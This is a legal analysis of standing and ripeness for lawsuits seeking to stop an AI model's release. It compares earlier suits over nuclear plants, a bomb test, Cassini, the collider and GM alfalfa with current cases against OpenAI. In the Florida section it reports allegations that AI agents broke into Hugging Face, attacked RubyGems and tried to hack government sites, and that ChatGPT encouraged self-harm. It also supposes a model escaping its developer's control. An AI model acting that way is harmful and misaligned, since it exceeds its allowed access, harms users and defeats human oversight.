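The D.C. Circuit ruled twice in 2006 on how likely a future harm must be, both times in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. In its first opinion, in March, the court spread the group's estimate of ten extra deaths over 145 years and 293 million Americans, which gave a risk of 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year. It called this risk trivial and dismissed the case. An expert for the pesticide industry had calculated that even if the group's members were immortal, they would wait about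 12,000 years for the first death.

In August the D.C. Circuit withdrew that opinion, because the EPA's own expert had explained that a lifetime risk was more appropriate than a yearly one. This time the judges looked at nonfatal skin cancer. The lifetime risk from the rule was about 1 in 200,000 according to the industry's expert and 1 in 129,000 according to the EPA's. The group had about 490,000 members, so:

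- 490,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.5 members;
- 490,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.8 members.

The court inferred that two to four of the group's members would get cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. It declined to say whether courts should use numbers in this way. The group then lost on the merits.

### How much of this survives?

The D.C. Circuit soon had doubts about its own ruling. In the 2007 tire case, Judge Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's mifepristone opinion, said that both the increase in risk and the total risk must be "substantial", and that courts should read the word very strictly. He also refused to let the group add up its 130,000 members' chances of being harmed, because he thought that combining remote claims didn't make them any less remote.

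The court nevertheless gave Public Citizen a chance to produce figures. The group's statistician estimated that one part of the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by 1.2 to 8.3 in 100,000. Even the low end, about 1 in 83,000, was higher than the pesticide risk, and the harm was worse. In its second *Public Citizen* opinion (2008), the court rejected the estimate as unreliable. The statistician had included recalled tires, which often failed because of defects rather than low pressure. He also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would trigger the warning earlier, but ignored the 39% in which it would come later. The judges added that if they had only the Supreme Court's precedents to follow, they would have rejected the group's standing without looking at any statistics.

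The argument from the number of members is even weaker. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a large environmental group must have some member whom the government's logging rules would harm, and required the group to identify one. Mank's law review article *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2011) examines what the decision means for the pesticide ruling. In an earlier article, Mank had read the decision as rejecting standing based on probabilities, but he writes that he has since somewhat changed his mind about its effect on the pesticide case. At the least, a group that sues an AI developer should name particular members and explain why each is at risk.

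### A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. If everyone is equally likely to be killed, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000.

This is not directly comparable with the EPA's 1 in 129,000, which is a lifetime risk. The court's first opinion mistakenly gave a 1 in 21 million chance of skin cancer "over the next 145 years", when its own method of calculation makes that a yearly figure. The table assumes a 70-year lifetime and a constant risk.

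| | Each year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the AI catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 15 |
| Nonfatal skin cancer from the pesticide rule | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 129,000 |

The catastrophe risk is roughly 9,000 times as high in either column. If the catastrophe could happen only once, the lifetime figure would change little, to about 1 in 20. Even if the danger lasted only one year, each person's risk would be 129 times the lifetime risk that the court accepted in the pesticide case.

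On the numbers alone the plaintiff should win easily, but she could still lose for several reasons.

The pesticide court could infer that some members would get cancer because, with 2.5 to 3.8 expected cases, the chance of at least one was above 90%. A catastrophe, by contrast, would harm many members at once. A group with 490,000 members would lose an average of 490 a year, but nobody would die in 99 years out of 100, and about 49,000 would die in the other year. Recruiting more members would increase the number of deaths in a catastrophe but not the chance of one.

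The 1% also covers AI in general, while the plaintiff is suing over one model. If Model M accounted for a twentieth of the danger, her yearly risk from it would be 1 in 20,000, still far above the pesticide risk. But if a competitor were about to release something similar, stopping Model M might barely reduce the danger, and the Elk Grove ruling requires that the order reduce it. Similarly, Public Citizen lost one of its claims because it never measured how much safer one of the two alternatives it had offered the agency would be than the rule.

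The 1% estimate would also be open to challenge. In the pesticide case, both sides relied on a quantitative model built by the EPA's expert. Public Citizen lost over two mistakes by its statistician, even though the statistician had data on real tire failures. There are no past AI catastrophes on record to count, so an estimate would rest largely on judgment, and a defendant's expert could attack almost every step.

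Finally, a court may object that everyone shares the risk. Kavanaugh held in the tire case that an increased risk can't itself be the injury, partly because everyone gets the "same dose". But he accepted that deaths and injuries in car crashes are personal, however many people suffer them. A plaintiff in the D.C. Circuit should therefore claim her own future death as the injury. That answers the objection, but she then has to show that her death is imminent, and a 1 in 1,000 chance doesn't sound like "certainly impending". In the Second Circuit, she could try to argue that exposure to the risk is enough.

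Kavanaugh also worried that judges would take over the work of Congress and government agencies. A suit against a private company raises less of that concern, and he noted that crash victims may be able to sue carmakers for damages. But he was talking about people who had already been in a crash, so his point does little to help someone suing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Do developers' own estimates help?

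A developer's own statements about its model's risks would probably carry weight, because courts have relied on what defendants say about their own risks. In *Baur*, the Second Circuit relied on the Agriculture Department's statements that sick cattle were especially likely to carry the disease and that inspectors might miss it. The court also inferred from the government's precautions that officials took the danger seriously. In the pesticide case, one of the two risk figures came from the EPA's expert. Public Citizen, by contrast, brought its own figures and had to defend them against the agency's criticism.

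A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. It would be awkward for a developer to call a danger imaginary after its chief executive had estimated its probability. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%.

Such a figure is too vague. If "really badly" meant a catastrophe within 25 years, a 25% chance would be about 1.1% a year, close to the example above. Over a century, it would be about 0.3% a year. The phrase might also cover outcomes in which few people die. And the estimate is about AI as a whole, whereas the Agriculture Department had described a particular hazard that its own policy allowed. A different developer could also say that it never agreed with the estimate.

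Published test results for a particular model are less dramatic but more useful, because they link a specific danger to a specific model. OpenAI published such a result when it announced that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If Model M's developer published a similar result, the patient could use it to show that criminals with access to the model could break into a hospital. She would still need evidence that they were likely to get past the model's safeguards and choose her hospital, and the developer would point to any safeguards it had announced with the result.

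The stage of the case also affects how much these statements help. Baur only had to survive an early motion to dismiss, and the court said he didn't yet need statistics or more specific scientific evidence. A plaintiff who wants to stop a release scheduled for two weeks from now needs a preliminary injunction, so she has to produce evidence almost immediately. A chief executive's estimate might be enough to survive a motion to dismiss but not to win the injunction.

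If relying on such statements makes candid developers easier to sue, their lawyers will advise them to say less about risk, and outsiders already know very little.

### What the Hawaii judge found speculative

On 28 April 2025, Hawaii announced that it would sue fossil fuel companies. The federal government sued Hawaii two days later to stop it, and Hawaii filed its own suit in state court the next day. Although Hawaii's suit was only a day away when the federal government sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the federal case in April 2026 for lack of standing.

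The judge found the harm speculative even if Hawaii was certain to sue. The federal government had to predict what claims Hawaii would bring, whether Hawaii would win, how the companies would react, and whether their reaction would damage federal interests such as commerce and energy policy. It had already got the first prediction wrong, because it expected a suit to regulate greenhouse gases and Hawaii instead accused the companies of deceptive marketing.

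The judge relied on the facts as of the day of filing, as the Supreme Court later did in *Trump v. California*, so Hawaii's suit, filed a day later, did not count. She considered it anyway and found the remaining steps just as speculative. She had also asked whether the federal government wanted to amend its complaint to account for Hawaii's suit, and it declined. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, reports that a federal court in Michigan reached a similar result and that the Justice Department was "exploring all options".

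The ruling concerned one government's attempt to block another's lawsuit, and the judge was also reluctant to interfere with a state court. But her reasoning about the chain would apply to Model M. Once the developer announces a release date, the patient should ask to amend any complaint she has already filed. She still has to explain what criminals will do with the model and why they will do it to her.

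## How did courts handle earlier attempts to stop a technology before its first use?

Since the 1970s, people have sued in American courts over nuclear reactors, a bomb test, a space probe, a particle collider and a genetically modified crop before the harm they feared had happened. Judges were more willing to hear these cases when a government had already made a decision and when the plaintiffs had a smaller, more ordinary injury than the one they feared. Most of the plaintiffs still lost, and only the crop's opponents kept a technology off the market for a significant time.

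### Nuclear power before an accident

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Power companies had said they wouldn't build reactors without a cap. In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina asked a federal court to declare the Act unconstitutional. They argued that it allowed a reactor to ruin them without ensuring that anyone would pay for the damage.

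No catastrophic nuclear reactor accident had happened. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) cites the Rasmussen Report, a safety study that put the risk of one at about one in a million per reactor per year. At least in theory, such a low risk made it hard to challenge a law whose limit on compensation would apply only after an accident.

*Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) concerned nuclear power plants that had not yet begun operating. The trial judge heard four days of evidence on standing and ripeness, and separated the damage that a major accident might cause from the effects the plants would have as soon as they operated. The U.S. Supreme Court found two of those immediate effects sufficient for standing. The plants would heat two lakes used for recreation and release small amounts of radiation. Chief Justice Burger left open whether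 the possibility of an accident, or the neighbors' present fear of one, would have been enough.

The neighbors had to connect the warming of the lakes to the cap on accident compensation. They argued that without the cap, Duke probably couldn't finish the plants, and the lakes would stay cool. Much of their evidence came from the industry, whose executives had been telling Congress since the 1950s that they badly needed the cap. Duke itself had reported that suppliers wanted the right to cancel their contracts if Congress let the cap lapse. Chief Justice Burger accepted the connection and also held that, outside taxpayer suits, a plaintiff's injury doesn't have to concern the same subject as her legal claim.

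The Court then had little difficulty finding the case ripe. Burger wrote that an accident would clear up much of the scientific uncertainty but wouldn't help a court decide whether the liability cap was constitutional. He added that waiting would hurt everyone, because the neighbors would continue to suffer their present injuries and the industry would remain unsure of its liability. The Court upheld the cap.

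Three justices would have dismissed the case. Justice Stewart called a future accident "sheer speculation" and couldn't see why an interest in the local water temperature should let anyone challenge a law about accidents. Justice Stevens thought the majority had given the country useful legal advice, which is not a court's job. *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act*, a 1978 comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, seems from its title to take a similar view. The Court later rejected a claim that rested on a chain of guesses in *Clapper*, so a plaintiff today would be unwise to rely on such a loose connection between the injury and the challenged law.

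Two utilities, rather than opponents of nuclear power, brought the Supreme Court's next important nuclear case on ripeness. They sued in 1978, arguing that federal law overrode two rules California had adopted in 1976 for new nuclear plants. The first barred the state's energy commission from certifying any new plant until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. The second required the commission to check, plant by plant, that there would be enough room to store used fuel until then.

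In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a challenge to California's moratorium on new nuclear plants was ripe, but a challenge to its rule on storing spent fuel was not. The moratorium applied statewide and raised a mainly legal question. Because a new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, a utility that waited for an answer would have to spend millions of dollars on a plant the state might never certify. Nobody knew, however, whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. Justice White added that, because the moratorium was lawful, uncertainty about storage was unlikely to change what the industry did.

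The Court had made the same distinction between the two cosmetics cases of 1967. Here the long preparation time also made waiting expensive, which helped the people who wanted to build. It would also help an AI developer if a state prohibited the release of a model the developer was about to spend heavily on training.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, which surprised many observers (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). California didn't have to show that any plant would injure a particular person, because a legislature doesn't need standing to pass a law.

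### A bomb and a rocket with fixed dates

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a five-megaton warhead under Amchitka, an island off Alaska. It had exploded a smaller device there in 1969, and Time reported that the disasters environmentalists had predicted had not happened. About four months before the new test, eight environmental groups sued. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), then less than two years old, required federal agencies to write a study of the environmental effects before taking any major action. The groups said the Commission's study understated the risks.

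The test was a real plan with government approval, and none of the seven rulings described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) turned on ripeness. The courts ran out of time instead:

- On 30 August, the trial judge ruled for the Commission after a short hearing and gave no reasons. His ruling also ended the groups' attempt to obtain government documents.
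- On 5 October, the appeals court reversed him, because the study had to mention responsible scientists who disagreed with the Commission.
- On 28 October, the appeals court let the judge inspect secret documents in private. It refused to delay the test, which the Commission had just scheduled for the following week.
- On 1 November, the judge released some of the documents and ruled for the Commission again.
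- On 3 November, the appeals court said that there was a substantial question about whether the test was legal, but that it couldn't answer such a technical question in three days.

Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, had warned in a memo that the blast might set off a great earthquake. According to the Commission's study, radioactive water would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Justice Douglas read Train's memo as saying that the water could well get there within ten years.

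In *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger* (1971), the Supreme Court was asked to stop a nuclear test. It heard the case at 9:30 on the morning of the test, according to the transcript. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to arm the warhead at 12:30 and explode it at 5. The government argued that even a few days' delay would probably set the test back a year and damage national security. With perhaps half an hour left, the justices voted four to three against stopping the test, and the majority gave no reasons. In dissents reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Douglas wrote that the Court should postpone the test because it plainly didn't have time to resolve the question before the explosion, and Justices Brennan and Marshall wanted to stop the test "to avoid mootness".

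The warhead exploded on schedule and no disaster followed. The appeals court had said the groups could still win their legal argument afterward, but a ruling that the explosion had been illegal would have come too late to prevent the earthquake that people had feared.

The Environmental Law Reporter suggests that the groups may have lost because the trial judge cut off their search for documents, and it took them 36 days to get that ruling reversed. Although they sued four months before the blast, under a statute that entitled them to information, they got the best evidence only five days before it. The patient who sues over Model M has 14 days between the announcement and the release.

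Opponents of the Cassini space probe had even less time, and the judge blamed them for it. NASA planned to launch Cassini toward Saturn on 13 October 1997, carrying 72.3 pounds of plutonium for power. The opponents feared that an accident at launch, or when the probe passed Earth again in 1999, would release the plutonium. The president approved the launch on 3 October, and two groups from Hawaii and Florida sued on 7 October. They said nobody could prepare, argue and appeal a case in the nine days the government had left them.

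In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (D. Haw. 1997), Judge Ezra found that NASA had made its final decision around 15 August, when it asked for the president's approval. The president is not an agency under NEPA, so the judge measured the groups' delay from NASA's request, not from the president's approval. Under his reasoning, the groups should have sued in August and had instead waited 53 days. I would not call the wait foolish, since the president could have said no, and the government might have used that possibility against a suit filed in August.

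The delay also weakened the groups' case. By the hearing on 10 October, the rocket stood fueled on the launch pad and might leak if it stayed there. NASA said each day of delay would cost it $1 million. The government estimated the risk of cancer deaths at one in 100,000 for an accident on the launch pad and one in a million for an accidental re-entry. Judge Ezra weighed these small risks against the certain cost of delay and the danger of leaving a fueled rocket on the pad, and refused to stop the launch.

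Wind and a software problem then delayed the launch by two days, and the groups asked the judge again to stop it. A grand jury had just indicted a company for supplying NASA with substandard parts, some of them for Cassini and its rocket. The government had known about the parts for at least two years but had not disclosed this because of the criminal investigation. The judge said this would have been "a different case" if NASA had not tested or replaced the parts. He refused again, and Cassini took off on 15 October. The Florida group had also tried, unsuccessfully, to stop NASA's Galileo launch in 1989 and its Ulysses launch in 1990.

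### The collider and the end of the world

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting as planned that year. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, had built the collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the Swiss-French border, to smash particles together. Wagner and Sancho claimed that the collisions might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other reactions that would destroy it. CERN's own safety review had found "no basis for any concerns".

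Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* reports that the plaintiffs who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider concentrated on the American agencies that helped pay for it, and didn't know whether CERN would appear in court. This choice of defendants largely decided the case. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on how CERN ran the machine. She concluded that the collider was therefore not a "major Federal action", so the National Environmental Policy Act didn't apply. She held that the money the agencies had budgeted for later years was "not ripe for consideration". She dismissed the suit that September without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing. Scientific American's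 *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* noted that the collider wasn't running at the time.

The Large Hadron Collider was already running by August 2010, when Walter Wagner lost his appeal in a lawsuit to stop it. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* notes that it had by then reached half its full energy. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Wagner had shown only "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the American government's failure to write an environmental study. An order against the American agencies wouldn't have stopped CERN from running the collider, and the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

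The appeal ended 29 months after Wagner and Sancho sued, so if they had been right about the black hole, the decision would have come too late to save anyone. But the ruling isn't binding precedent, and much of it depends on the plaintiffs suing defendants who didn't control the alleged danger. Someone who sues an American AI developer over its own model would avoid that problem, because the developer controls the model.

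Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered what a judge should do if a claim like this cleared the procedural obstacles. He argued that the usual test for a preliminary injunction starts to break down when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. A judge normally compares what each side stands to lose and how likely the loss is. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people means eight expected deaths, which a judge could perhaps weigh against the harm from delaying an experiment. At one in a million, it would be 8,000, and nobody can tell the judge which estimate is right. If the judge treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance above zero would justify stopping almost anything.

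Expert witnesses don't solve this problem because, in Johnson's view, they all have a personal stake. A physicist may want to protect a career, and a critic may be afraid of dying. Johnson therefore proposed that judges, who know much more about conflicts of interest than about black holes, examine how the experts reached their conclusions. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes or been credulous or careless, and whether bias or outside influence had affected them.

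Johnson mentioned "artificially intelligent machines" as one technology that might produce the next such case, and his approach would suit a frontier model fairly well. A judge could not work out for herself whether Model M might escape its developer's control, but she could find out who tested it, how long they had, whether the testers would lose money if the company postponed the release, and whether the company relaxed its safety criteria after seeing the results. She could ask these questions only if the plaintiff had already established standing, which Wagner never did.

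### A crop that had already reached some fields

The alfalfa case is a less exact match, because farmers had planted some of the crop before any judge intervened. Monsanto had engineered Roundup Ready alfalfa to survive the company's weedkiller. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture let farmers plant it without restrictions, even though the department had not done a full environmental study. Conventional growers and environmental groups sued the following year because they feared the engineered gene would spread into ordinary alfalfa.

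The trial judge found that the department had violated NEPA. According to Case Briefs Co's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, he canceled the approval, banned new planting after 30 March 2007 until the department finished a study, and set conditions for handling the seed already in the ground. The government didn't appeal the NEPA finding, so the Supreme Court considered only his orders (Dorsey & Whitney, 2010).

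Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* reports that the Court found the growers had standing because the trial judge had found a reasonable probability that the gene would get into their crops. Justice Alito also counted the cost of testing and protecting those crops, which the growers would have to pay even if the gene never reached them. Three years later, in *Clapper*, he refused to count what people had spent on precautions against surveillance. The growers' precautions probably counted because contamination of their fields was much more likely than the surveillance feared in *Clapper*.

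The Court then struck down the injunction by seven votes to one, partly because it was premature. The trial judge had barred the department from approving the crop even in part, for instance with limits on where farmers could grow it, before the department had decided to do so. In a passage quoted in Biofortified's *Supreme Court decides on alfalfa case* (2010), the Court said the growers could file a new suit "if and when" the department tried a partial approval, and that a sufficiently limited one might carry almost no risk of spreading the gene. The Court also called an injunction a "drastic and extraordinary remedy", according to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed* (2010).

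Monsanto had won, but it still couldn't sell the seed. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010) points out that the original approval was still cancelled, so the crop had to wait for the environmental study. The department approved it again in January 2011, without restrictions. The growers had kept new plantings out of American fields for nearly four years, mainly because the government had skipped that required study.

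This is a reason for the patient in the Model M example to ask for a narrow order, such as one that stops the release planned for 15 June in its present form. If she asked the judge to block every version of the model, the developer could answer that a version with better safeguards might not endanger her.

### Dates, decisions and smaller injuries

| Case | Suit filed | Government decision | Injury apart from a disaster | Result on timing |
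|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Power | 1973, during construction | Cap on liability | Heated lakes, low-level radiation | Ripe |
| California moratorium | 1978 | Statewide ban | Wasted planning costs | Ripe |
| California storage rule | 1978 | None yet on any plant | Little | Unripe |
| Amchitka | About four months before the test | Approval of the test | Incomplete study | No time left to decide |
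| Cassini | Six days before the planned launch | NASA's decision in August | None that the judge accepted | Too late for an emergency order |
| Collider | March 2008, before the start | Partial funding only | None | Future funding unripe, fear speculative |
| Alfalfa | After approval and some planting | Approval of the crop | Cost of testing and protecting crops | Suit allowed, part of the order premature |

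Having a government decision to challenge seems to have mattered most. All the plaintiffs who avoided the objection that they had sued too early had one, while the collider's opponents could cite only the government's minority share of the funding. This is partly because the plaintiffs relied on NEPA, which applies only to federal agencies.

A fixed date made it harder to call a suit speculative, but it also gave the judges a deadline. The Amchitka and Cassini plaintiffs knew exactly what would happen and when, but neither group got a court order in time. A suit did not always need a fixed date to succeed. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit considered a challenge to the government's program to develop breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. According to the opinion, Congress had authorized a first demonstration plant, and the Atomic Energy Commission was still negotiating over it.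 The court nevertheless required an environmental study of the whole program, because a study that came too late could not influence the decision.

The courts in *Duke Power* and the alfalfa case relied mostly on the smaller injuries. A reactor's hot water, for example, would warm a lake even if there was never an accident. None of these courts held that the risk of a catastrophe was enough by itself. The Amchitka case comes closest, because several judges took the danger of an earthquake seriously, but the groups' legal claim was that the government had left information out of a study.

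The feared disasters also didn't happen, so the judges look wiser in hindsight than they could have known at the time. If the Amchitka blast had caused a great earthquake, lawyers would probably cite the four-to-three vote as the classic example of a court waiting too long.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A private developer doesn't normally need a federal agency's decision to release a model, and it has no duty under NEPA to study the effects first. The Amchitka groups could demand documents because a statute required the government to disclose opposing views, but the patient has no similar right to Model M's test results. The Supreme Court could tell the alfalfa growers to return to court when the department acted because the department had to act in public, whereas an AI developer can announce a model and release it on the same day.

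Opponents of an AI model would also have more trouble finding a smaller injury that blocking its release would remedy. Duke Power's neighbors complained of hot water in their lakes, and they expected the reactors to close if they won, which would have removed both the hot water and the risk of an accident. People who live near a data center may similarly suffer from its noise or its demand for water, but an order against releasing Model M wouldn't make the data center any quieter, since the developer would use the same computers for something else. The noise would give them standing to sue over the data center, but probably not over the model.

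A judge can still order a developer to switch off a hosted model after its release, whereas no order can undo a bomb's explosion. Open weights are more like the alfalfa, but they may be harder to contain, because the judge in that case could set conditions for fields whose owners were known, and the people who hold copies of the weights may not be.

Some of the differences favor people who sue over AI. A trained model has no fuel that could leak during a month's delay, so a developer arguing against the delay would have to rely on lost money and lost ground to competitors. AI developers have also published test results showing that their models have dangerous abilities, whereas the collider's builders insisted that it was completely safe and gave Wagner no similar evidence.

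## What has happened to lawsuits against AI developers over future harm?

By mid-November 2026, none of the main American lawsuits over future harm from AI had delayed a frontier model. Federal judges dismissed two of them, in 2024 and 2025, because the plaintiffs mostly raised worries about society in general. Florida, a group of eight states, and four nonprofits sued in 2026. They rely on harm that AI has already done, ask courts to prevent more of it, and are still waiting for rulings.

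### Cousart v. OpenAI

In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs complained to a federal court in Northern California about AI's risks to humanity. The judge accepted that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but dismissed the complaint on 24 May 2024, telling the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Some of their complaint was a policy grievance, which a federal court can't settle. A federal judge in Hawaii quoted the ruling in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

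Waiting would not have fixed that problem. A premature claim may ripen when a developer announces a release, but an objection to how the country is handling AI remains an objection to policy even when a release is imminent.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI, partly through a new Office of AI Safety. When that failed, he sued OpenAI in federal court on 6 May 2025, representing himself. He asked the judge to bar the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban, and that OpenAI had already endorsed the measures he was demanding, including a promise to put 20% of its resources into safety research.

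Hunt made five claims under Hawaii law. He argued that OpenAI was creating a public nuisance, that its products were defective in design, that it had designed them negligently, and that it had failed to warn people about them. He also relied on the public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect its natural resources.

ChatGPT was already on the market, so OpenAI couldn't argue that it might never release the product, but the harm Hunt described was still in the future. The judge dismissed the case on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing and didn't need to discuss ripeness. So a release doesn't make a claim timely if the injury remains uncertain.

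Hunt alleged that professional jobs in Hawaii "could face" disruption, that AI "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge, and that AI systems "might impact" defense infrastructure. The judge emphasized the tentative words in each allegation and found the harms too speculative under *Clapper*. They were also too general to count as concrete injuries. The judge quoted the stricter "certainly impending" standard without mentioning "substantial risk", but allegations this tentative would probably have failed either test. Better drafting, such as naming a Hawaiian translator who was losing work to ChatGPT, might have helped a little, but the translator would then have been the more natural plaintiff.

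Hunt also had no personal stake that set him apart from other residents. He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy were enough, and cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that had allowed such people to sue. The judge replied that anyone suing in federal court has to meet the stricter federal standard. In 1988, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii had already refused to treat a plaintiff's "computer expertise" as a reason to let him sue. Standing depends on who will be hurt rather than who is right, with the slightly odd result that the people who understand a technical danger best get no credit for it.

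The judge's final reason was that other companies could continue to offer similar systems in Hawaii, so an order against OpenAI might not solve the problems Hunt described.

The plaintiff never got a ruling on his request for emergency relief. He filed a motion for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction with his first complaint, but the motion lapsed when he amended the complaint 16 days later. He repeated the request in the new complaint, but it had no effect there because federal rules require a separate motion. The judge didn't decide whether the plaintiff could sue at all until 134 days after the original filing. The patient who sues over Model M has only 14 days, so the same mistake could leave no time to get emergency relief.

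The judge dismissed the case but gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to rewrite four of his claims, because he could "conceivably" describe an actual or imminent injury. The judge permanently dismissed the public trust claim because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies. OpenAI had also argued that AI regulation is a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president, but the judge declined to decide this.

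### Florida's case about ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, started his case against OpenAI with people who had already been hurt. On 1 June 2026 he sued several OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. His office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted minors, and that OpenAI collected young children's data without their parents' consent. It makes ten claims, including deceptive business practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

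In the claim about defective design, Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman themselves feared human extinction but "chose to release their product anyway". He then cited what he called more immediate dangers, such as deaths that followed ChatGPT's advice on self-harm or violence. He asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders to protect children's data and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. He did not specifically ask the court to halt new models.

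Uthmeier's case largely avoids the objections that defeated Hunt. As a state attorney general, he doesn't have to show that ChatGPT has hurt him. He also alleges deaths that have already happened, so nobody can dismiss the whole case as a prediction of future harm.

OpenAI first moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court because the state had cited a federal law on children's online privacy. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), the state asked Judge Cannon on 10 July to send the case back, arguing that it had sued only under Florida law and had mentioned the federal law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. Mealey's (2026), in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, reported on 10 September that the judge had granted the request.

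Florida had tried to keep its case out of federal court by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. The dispute over which court would hear the case still took most of the summer and resolved nothing else. If Model M's developer also moved the patient's case to federal court on 2 June, the patient could easily spend the whole 14 days arguing about the right court, unless the federal judge was willing to issue an emergency order in the meantime.

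### A request to stop new models

Back in state court, Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wanted to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also wanted minors kept off ChatGPT and objected to features that make the chatbot seem human or keep people talking. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that the request covers both OpenAI and Altman personally.

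Florida had new evidence from a series of incidents over the summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state also cited an attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers, attempts to hack US government websites, and one agent's access to an Australian site for health insurance statistics. It pointed to a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

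Florida also argued that OpenAI had already endorsed what the state was asking for. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote, referring to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The lawyers meant that OpenAI's leaders had said they favored slowing down but would not stop on their own. Uthmeier said in a video that Altman could join the request if he had meant it.

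This clever argument might make it harder for OpenAI to claim that an order would ruin it. But a company can want a rule that slows everyone down without wanting one that applies only to itself. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, took roughly this position. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as wanting policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

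Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates a pause of this kind from 20 September to 1 October, which means it began eight days before Florida's motion and ended three days after it. If the judge had taken a month to rule, OpenAI could have argued when the motion was filed that there was no training to stop, then resumed training before the ruling.

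Florida will also have to explain how a complaint about ChatGPT supports an order about future models. A temporary injunction usually protects a plaintiff's claims until the court can decide them, and the state's original requests concerned what OpenAI was already selling. Florida can answer that it also asked the court to end a public nuisance and "halt the threat of future harm". That phrase is broad enough to cover new models, but the nuisance Florida described was ChatGPT.

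The motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal.

### Eight more states

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

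The states share Florida's advantage of being able to sue over harm to people who have already used ChatGPT, but the order they want has even less to do with that harm. A teenager who got dangerous advice from a chatbot was not hurt by a self-improving model, and stopping OpenAI from building one would not make the chatbot's advice safer. In *Duke Power*, the nuclear power case, the neighbors could sue over the warming of lakes while challenging a law about accidents, but they expected that winning would prevent the warming.

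The condition is also demanding. A company can try to align a model and publish its test results, but "ensure" suggests something close to a guarantee. If nobody can provide one yet, the order would amount to a ban on self-improving models. The states may want that, but a judge who thinks they do will probably ask for better evidence than one who thinks OpenAI only has to complete some paperwork.

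### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

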